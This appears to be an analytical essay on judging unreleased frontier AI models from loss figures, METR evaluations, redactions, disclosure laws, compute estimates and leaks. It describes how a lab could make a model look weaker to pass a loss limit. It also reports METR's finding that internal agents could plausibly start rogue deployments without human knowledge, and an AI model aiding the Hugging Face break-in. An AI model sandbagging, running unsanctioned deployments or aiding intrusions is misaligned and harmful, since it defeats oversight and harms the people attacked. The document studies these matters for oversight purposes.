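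The second drawback would be especially serious under a binding limit, since a lab could benefit from making its model look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A lab could be more subtle by making its model give a probability of one in 500 million to the tokens that make up 0.5% of the test. Each of those tokens has a negative logarithm of about 20, so they add about 0.1 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would then score about 0.78 and appear to comply easily with a limit that forbids losses below 0.70. An outside auditor might notice the strange probabilities, but only with access to more than the average loss.

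Ivanov also estimated how much progress would continue under a limit that every lab obeyed honestly. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models that came out between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of the base model and corrected it for the tokenizer. A linear formula then predicted the ECI score from that number and the release date:

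$$\text{ECI}=a+b\cdot(\text{log-perplexity})+c\cdot(\text{release date}).$$

The coefficient $c$, the improvement per year among models with equally good base models, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so $c$ is 52% of that rate (95% interval 35% to 75%). If these results apply to the frontier labs, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

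The formula explains about 90% of the variation in scores. But Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models, especially under a limit that left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Labs would then put more effort into both, so progress might slow less than estimated.

Kaplan's figures give some reason to expect this. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, OpenAI gained 22 AECI points with almost no change in loss. Anthropic gained 10 points in about eight months, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both rates are more than twice Ivanov's 6.9 points a year, though Ivanov's figure uses a different index. Both gains came when labs were first applying reinforcement learning on a large scale, and they may be hard to repeat.

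Kaplan proposes that labs instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He admits that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial. These measures would cover much of what loss leaves out, but a lab can't test most of them until it has a model that can carry out tasks, whereas it can measure loss during pretraining.

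## What outside evaluators and governments are allowed to see

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their pretraining losses, but nobody outside the companies could check the numbers. A few outsiders see much more. Evaluators such as METR sign agreements that let them test unreleased models or read internal data, and governments can demand information by law. How much everyone else learns depends on what these evaluators and officials are allowed to disclose.

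### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast they were improving. METR ran its own tests on the internal models and on public ones.

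METR therefore had much of what it would need to estimate the capability gap at four companies at about the same time, but its executive summary contains no such estimate. Instead, METR judges the four companies together, concluding that their internal agents plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust. This judgment indicates roughly what the best internal agents could do in early 2026, but not whether one company's agents were better than another's. METR says it tried not to invite such comparisons.

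METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, would have been hard to apply to the strongest models anyway. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose a company's public model has a true horizon of 20 hours and its unreleased model has one of 40. METR could not tell them apart with any confidence, even though the second is far better, because both horizons are above 16 hours.

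The participants had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them. But they could redact or anonymize their own non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so a reader interested in capability for its own sake can't tell what is missing. Companies could also leave silently before approving any disclosures, so readers can't tell whether any started besides the four that finished.

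METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

Most of METR's other published work from 2026 is about Anthropic. METR's list of updates through November 5 includes six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and monitoring, two of OpenAI's, and none devoted to Google. Outsiders therefore know much more about Anthropic's unreleased models than about OpenAI's or Google's, but this doesn't mean Anthropic has more to hide or a larger lead.

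In one of those reviews, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think the evidence supported this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own later tests had found limits to the model's abilities and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. The lack of public reports would not be evidence about an unreleased model, because the public could not have used it.

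### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn went much deeper. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the arrangements. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

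METR's list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts of a future model's results. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models itself. The spring report and the autumn assessment therefore complement each other. In the spring METR could test the models but saw each company only briefly, while in the autumn it had 11 weeks with one company's records but depended on that company's scores.

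METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade, about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said that it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much.

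### The AECI trend

The main public evidence is the trend in Anthropic's AECI scores. METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

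The unreleased models matter a lot to this result. Brinsa writes that METR knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put models that never went on sale on the same timeline as the others. An earlier Anthropic system card had estimated a speedup of about 1.7, and Mowshowitz credits the newer internal models for the increase to 1.9. He says that with only the public models, one could still argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

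The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the possible error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

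dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, posted several redrawn versions of METR's chart on LessWrong. One of them combines a sudden jump at Mythos with a slope of 1.63 times the earlier one, and it fits about as well as METR's line by eye. The choice makes little difference to the past but more to the future. Suppose the old rate was 14 points a year, and the scores have risen by 26.6 points in the last year. A slope of 1.9 times the old one explains this exactly, but so does a jump of 3.8 points plus a slope of 1.63 times the old one. If nothing changes, the first line predicts another 26.6 points next year and the second predicts 22.8.

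The chart includes two unreleased Anthropic models, Model 2 and an early version of a "Model 3", with the same dates as public models. dprkay estimates they were 1.6 to 1.7 points better, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace, so Model 2's small lead over public models was apparently not a one-off. dprkay cautions that the error bars are very large and that the whole change in slope might be noise.

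### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025, though it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

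In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives an argument that makes this estimate compatible with models improving only twice as fast, although the two figures seem hard to reconcile. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on this assessment or see the unredacted version.

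Her argument starts from the fact that models improve because of both more training compute and better methods. If a share $s$ of the old progress came from compute, and growth in compute has not sped up, then the methods must improve $x$ times as fast to double the total, where

$$s+(1-s)x=2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{2-s}{1-s}.$$

If compute accounted for a third of the old progress, $x$ is 2.5, and if it accounted for half, $x$ is 3. Cotra starts from the same range but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

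Finding better methods also takes labor from researchers and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and compute. If compute for experiments stays on its old path, doubling or tripling the rate requires four to nine times as much effective labor. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

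This is close to the staff's 12, but Cotra says the number could plausibly be much higher or lower. For example, if labor matters more than experiments, much less labor is needed. The calculation shows that a large personal speedup is consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that either has happened.

### The objection that Anthropic was catching up

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread of short posts that goes back to 2024, offers a different explanation of the AECI trend. The top ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. When nostalgebraist separated the scores by company, the speedup turned out to be OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. They sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and this is visible in the public ECI without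 any internal data.

So each company has sped up once, at different times. If AI agents had doubled the pace of an industry that reasoning models had already doubled, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. That would have raised Epoch AI's rate from about 14 points a year to about 28, but in September a single straight line still fit the whole period since 2024. nostalgebraist asks why people shouldn't conclude that Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

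This is a good objection, and some of METR's findings are consistent with it. METR accepts that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025, and its lower estimate for all developers together is what we would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, so such models can have an effect of this size.

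The timing is a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the change in its trend. The explanation therefore has to depend on when Anthropic scaled up this kind of training rather than when it adopted it, and only Anthropic can date that precisely. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted the reasons, so readers can't tell how well METR's evidence addresses the objection.

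Later data from other companies might help show whether AI assistance speeds up research. If it doubles the pace, OpenAI's progress should speed up again, beyond the speedup of 2024. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 could be the first sign of this, although OpenAI may also have been catching up. If OpenAI's benchmark scores follow their earlier trend through 2027 despite heavy use of agents, nostalgebraist will look right.

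### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

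Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details could show other labs how to go faster.

A rival that learned that one stage of training had improved much faster than the others would know where to put its researchers, even without knowing the method. But an outsider would need the same information to judge whether AI or something else caused the speedup. METR said that, as a result, readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

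Even if Anthropic published the missing evidence, it probably wouldn't settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Chan and Huamani also report disagreements within METR's team.

Greater access seems to bring more redaction, whatever the formal rules. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the entire review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the conclusions did not change. But those reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal.

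Even a heavily redacted assessment can correct what a company has told the public. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Readers of the public report learned this almost three months after that report came out.

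In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. She thinks outsiders will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but shouldn't also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only conclusions, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one, and a company can pick the friendly one. She also thinks publication is the main way researchers at competing companies learn about each other's safety practices.

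Anthropic thinks evaluators should have deep access and share evidence and reasoned conclusions without disclosing everything they see, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Cotra and Anthropic both expect rivals to read what METR publishes. Cotra considers that a benefit when the subject is safety, while Anthropic considers it a drawback when the subject is the speed of research. An assessment of how AI speeds up research covers both subjects, which makes the conflict unusually hard to avoid.

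METR's independence has limits too. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's contributions.

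Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the unredacted evidence without giving it to competitors.

### How long testers get before a release

Most outside testing is shorter and covers a model that is about to go on sale. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table shows some of these periods, along with METR's more recent test of Mythos 5.1.

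| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
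| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. METR had half that time for Mythos 5.1, and the UK institute had less than a sixth of it for Opus 4.6. These examples may not be typical, because companies often don't say how long testers had.

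A short test tends to underestimate what a model can do. Testers have to connect the model to their tools, find the instructions and settings that work best, and repeat the test when something breaks. If each round of long tasks takes two working days, testers can finish one round in three days and ten in 20. If a model fails the first round because of a badly designed tool, it would look weak after three days but might look very strong after 20. The problem gets worse as models improve, since the tasks that challenge them take longer to run.

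Some questions can't be answered in the time evaluators get. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another two days later. The model came out on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. A reader who knew only that Apollo had access might have assumed it found nothing wrong.

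The testers may also have a different version from the one customers get. For example, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. And when tests are tied to a release, nobody has to schedule one for a model the company never plans to release, such as Model 2.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. But the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use.

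California's government learns somewhat more than the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Because they cover risks rather than capabilities, an official who reads one may not learn how far an unreleased model is ahead of the public one.

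At the current pace of 14 points a year, a lab gains 3.5 points in the three months between summaries, which is more than twice Model 2's reported lead over Mythos 5. A company could start using a model the day after it sends a summary and replace it with a better one before the next is due.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under both laws, outsiders will probably learn about a company's procedures and safety incidents more often than about the abilities of its unreleased models.

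The EU AI Act goes further in some ways. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed $10^{25}$ operations, which can be before training ends. Companies that signed the code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, also promise to give the EU's AI Office, but not the public, a report on each such model by the time they put it on the European market. The report describes how the company has used the model, including to develop other models.

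Whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally is disputed. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service. A lab might argue that a model used only by its researchers is therefore exempt. But if that model writes the training data for a product sold in Europe, the process is much less clearly "purely internal". Pistillo's memorandum on the Act sets out arguments on both sides.

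In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper identified general weaknesses in the American and European rules of 2025. Unclear definitions can leave internal systems outside the rules. Checks at a single point in time miss later changes to a system, such as those between a model's training checkpoints. And regulators often can't ask about a system because they don't know it exists. This last problem seems the hardest to fix, since better definitions don't help regulators who are unaware of the system.

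The public now has to trust METR's judgment. The disclosures about internal models that Charnock and colleagues propose would help with that, but they would reveal some business secrets. Giving the sensitive parts only to a regulator would protect the secrets better, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's judgment.

Sometimes a law that isn't about AI leads a lab to disclose something about its AI. In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a detailed filing about risks to the business. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. From her reading of METR's assessment, she thought it already had.

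### US government access before release

The US government has sought earlier access to the models themselves. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government their top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly what the European code recommends. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a one-week window for Opus 4.6, according to miclchen.

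The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But that same month, the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that knows the government can block its release has a strong reason to submit its model voluntarily.

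The public knows little about how the framework works. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the government has tested or what it found, and they can't infer anything from its silence about a model.

The framework is also least useful for models that a company doesn't release, because the 30 days are counted back from a release. METR's arrangement with Anthropic doesn't depend on a release date, and such arrangements may become more common. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. It has engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

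## What can be read from computing power, leaks and silence

Most outsiders have no agreement with a lab and no power to demand its records, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the data centers a company uses, the models it tests anonymously, leaked documents and employees' remarks. This evidence has revealed facts about unreleased models, but people often draw conclusions it doesn't support.

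### Chips and data centers

A large data center is hard to hide, because it needs permits, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses such evidence to estimate the capacity of individual sites. Three sites set capacity records in quick succession, including one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

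Observers can also track chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Broadcom had doubled its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, in a single quarter (measured in computing power). Google rents TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, so the increase doesn't by itself show that Google was preparing an enormous training run. Much of the world's supply also goes to users other than the frontier labs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied labs together probably had under half.

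The usual error is to treat a lab's total capacity as if it all went into one model. The number of operations in a training run is

$$C=n\cdot t\cdot r\cdot u,$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $t$ the time in seconds, $r$ the peak speed of a chip in operations per second, and $u$ the fraction of that speed the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives 30% to 50% as typical for $u$. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that, a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes about 29,000 H100s 100 days. A site with 300,000 of them could finish the same run in 10 days, do one ten times as large in 100 days, or spend the whole period answering customers' questions. A satellite photograph wouldn't tell these apart.

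### Estimates of training compute

If a company publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can estimate the training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Frontier labs rarely publish either figure, so Epoch AI often works backward from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known compute, then finds the point on the curve that matches the unknown model's score.

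Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was $4.6\times10^{24}$ operations and the true figure was $1.0\times10^{24}$. The method assumes that every lab gets about as much ability out of each operation, so it would tend to overestimate the compute of an efficient developer. Using such an estimate as evidence of a model's capability is also circular, because the estimate is derived from the model's test scores.

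Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, so its figures for recent systems depend more on judgment. It put Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, at $1.5\times10^{26}$ operations, partly by assuming that Anthropic had scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5 at $6.6\times10^{25}$. It labels both figures "speculative", which in its database means that the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower. For Opus 4, the range would be about $5\times10^{24}$ to $5\times10^{27}$, although Epoch AI's notes give a narrower probable range of $5\times10^{25}$ to $2\times10^{26}$. It gives no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

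### What McCandlish disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute Anthropic uses for training. Most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Labs usually keep such figures secret, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage to publishing them. backslashN (2026) wrote in a LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the total includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

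Epoch AI's central estimate for Opus 4, a 2025 model, was already 50% above that limit. Epoch AI had found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Applying that rate to the Opus 4 estimate gives about $7.5\times10^{26}$ operations for a successor a year later, at least 7.5 times what most of the 2026 models used. But McCandlish's statement is consistent with Epoch AI's very wide range, and Opus 4 may have been above the limit.

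Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, had made a more specific guess of $3\times10^{26}$ operations for the Opus 4 series. Replying to backslashN, Nesov considered a figure about a quarter of that. The lower figure assumes that Anthropic used the equivalent of 25,000 H100s rather than 50,000, and 16-bit arithmetic rather than 8-bit, which is twice as fast on those chips. Each change halves the number of operations. Epoch AI doesn't adjust its figures for precision, so two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when they describe the same chips running for the same time.

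Nesov also pointed out that the word "most" allows for several exceptions. Fable and Mythos could each have used more than $10^{26}$ operations, and Opus 5.5 probably could have too. Smaller models that Anthropic released that year, such as Haiku 5.5, help make up the majority. McCandlish was writing about released models, so his statement sets no limit on unreleased ones.

The disclosure still makes it harder to infer a model's capability from its compute. Grok 4, from xAI, had the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Better methods can make up for a smaller run. Nesov guesses that methods from 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation. If so, and if Fable 5 took $3\times10^{26}$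 operations, a model of the same quality trained with those methods would take $10^{26}$. An outsider who knew only the two totals would rank the second model well below the first.

Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, so a run's total compute is a much worse guide to a model's ability than the model's loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in any run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a legal threshold of $10^{25}$ operations instead of the $10^{26}$ in California's SB 53.

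The small runs also leave a lab like Anthropic with a lot of spare compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50 (an assumed price), a run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $175 million, or less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to customers, experiments and synthetic data. Anthropic could have trained a far larger model in secret without much changing its total spending. The calculation also suggests that the $1 billion AI Frontiers gave for a frontier run in 2025 is much too high for most of these Claude models.

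### Anonymous models on public leaderboards

Companies sometimes test an upcoming model in public under a made-up name. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an early version of GPT-4.1 as "Quasar Alpha" on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. That August, an image model called "nano-banana" attracted attention on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Google then revealed that it was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

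In both cases, the release followed within weeks. An anonymous model is therefore better evidence of what a company is about to sell than of the best model it has. It can also be hard to tell whose model it is. People often ask it, but a model trained on another company's outputs may give that company's name.

Scores from these tests also tend to be too high, because companies can try many versions and publicize the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta then advertised second place for an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, but the downloadable version ranked far lower.

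### Leaks, staff remarks and security incidents

Anthropic accidentally revealed Claude Mythos in late March 2026. AI Daily Brief's *Anthropic Accidentally Revealed Their Most Powerful Model Ever* (2026), dated March 27, describes a new tier above Opus and a "step change" in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for a month by then. Anthropic officially announced the model 11 days later, and the system card confirmed a large increase in capabilities.

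This leak was accurate about the model's existence and approximate standing, but much less useful for numbers. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used leaked information about a tier called "Capybara" to argue that Anthropic had probably used more compute, but found no reliable estimate of how much. Leaked documents are often drafts with promotional language, and companies change their plans. A reader who expected Mythos Preview to go on general sale like earlier Claude models would have been wrong, because Anthropic decided against it due to the model's capabilities. Model names in leaked code are even weaker evidence, since a programmer can add a name for a product that the company later cancels.

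Staff remarks can be very informative when read literally. In January 2025, a rumor spread that Anthropic had used a larger, hidden model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved, and said that 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. His denial covered only how Anthropic had trained 3.5 Sonnet, so it left open whether a larger model existed. Epoch AI used a similar remark about the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate that model's compute, but could only narrow it to between $1.1\times10^{25}$ and $1.0\times10^{26}$ operations.

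A security incident can reveal a model its developer never meant to mention. Without the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the public might never have heard of the unnamed OpenAI model that helped carry it out. But incidents can make hidden models seem further ahead than they are, because the attacking model may have had its safeguards off while public models have theirs on. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that closed models did not help Hugging Face when it tried to defend itself, so it used the open-weight GLM 5.2. The newsletter's team asked Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of its own software, and both refused. Comparing what the attacking agents did with what these products would do therefore measures the effect of the safeguards as well as any difference in ability.

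### Combining signals

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one, but only if they are at least partly independent. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim false})}.$$

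Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has an unreleased model a full generation ahead of its public one, which gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A journalist then reports that such a model exists. The outsider thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the model exists and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds rise to 0.75 and the probability to 43%. If a second journalist, with different sources, publishes an equally informative report, the odds rise to 2.25 and the probability to 69%.

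If the second journalist only rewrote the first one's article, the second report would have appeared whether or not the model exists. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 43%. Many cases fall between copying and independent confirmation. Two employees who attended the same internal presentation may have misunderstood it in the same way, but the second one's account still confirms that the first didn't invent it. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the second employee, the probability would be 53%.

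The coverage of McCandlish's statement shows how one source can look like several. 财联社's wire report *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) attributes the compute figure to Anthropic. IT之家 attributes it to McCandlish, while Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* credits the company's chief science officer, who is Kaplan. 机器之心 names both men. All four reports rely on one company's records, though a reader might take them for independent reports based on two witnesses. The repetition does little harm here, because the company is in a position to know. If the original had been an anonymous rumor with a likelihood ratio of 3, treating four copies as independent would have raised a 20% probability to 95% instead of 43%.

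Shared mistakes help identify copies. One passage in 机器之心's article says that Fable 5.2 came out in September, but Anthropic released it on November 9. Any other article that repeats this error probably used 机器之心's as its source.

The same reasoning applies to the more than two dozen people who told Axios about far more powerful models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their accounts are stronger evidence than a single source but weaker than two dozen independent ones, because colleagues hear many of the same things. Anthropic's internal test scores, published ten days later, are better corroboration. Although they come from the same company, they could have contradicted the accounts by showing only a small gap.

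### Anthropic and Google in December 2026

The table lists the two companies' main disclosures up to December 5.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining loss | Figures for public models and three unreleased ones | None known |
| Internal capability scores | AECI scores for the same models | None known |
| Training compute | Under $10^{26}$ operations for most models released in 2026 | None known for recent models |
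| Internal use | Uses of Model 2, and measures of AI's role in research | A coding assistant for staff, in 2025 |
| Outside evaluation | METR's four-company report, several reviews and an 11-week assessment | METR's four-company report |
| Mathematical feats | Riemann hypothesis | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture |

Anthropic's most useful disclosure is in the article Kaplan published on December 4. 机器之心 took these AECI scores from its charts:

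| Model | Date | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | June | 169.9 |
| Unreleased | August | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | November | 186.3 |

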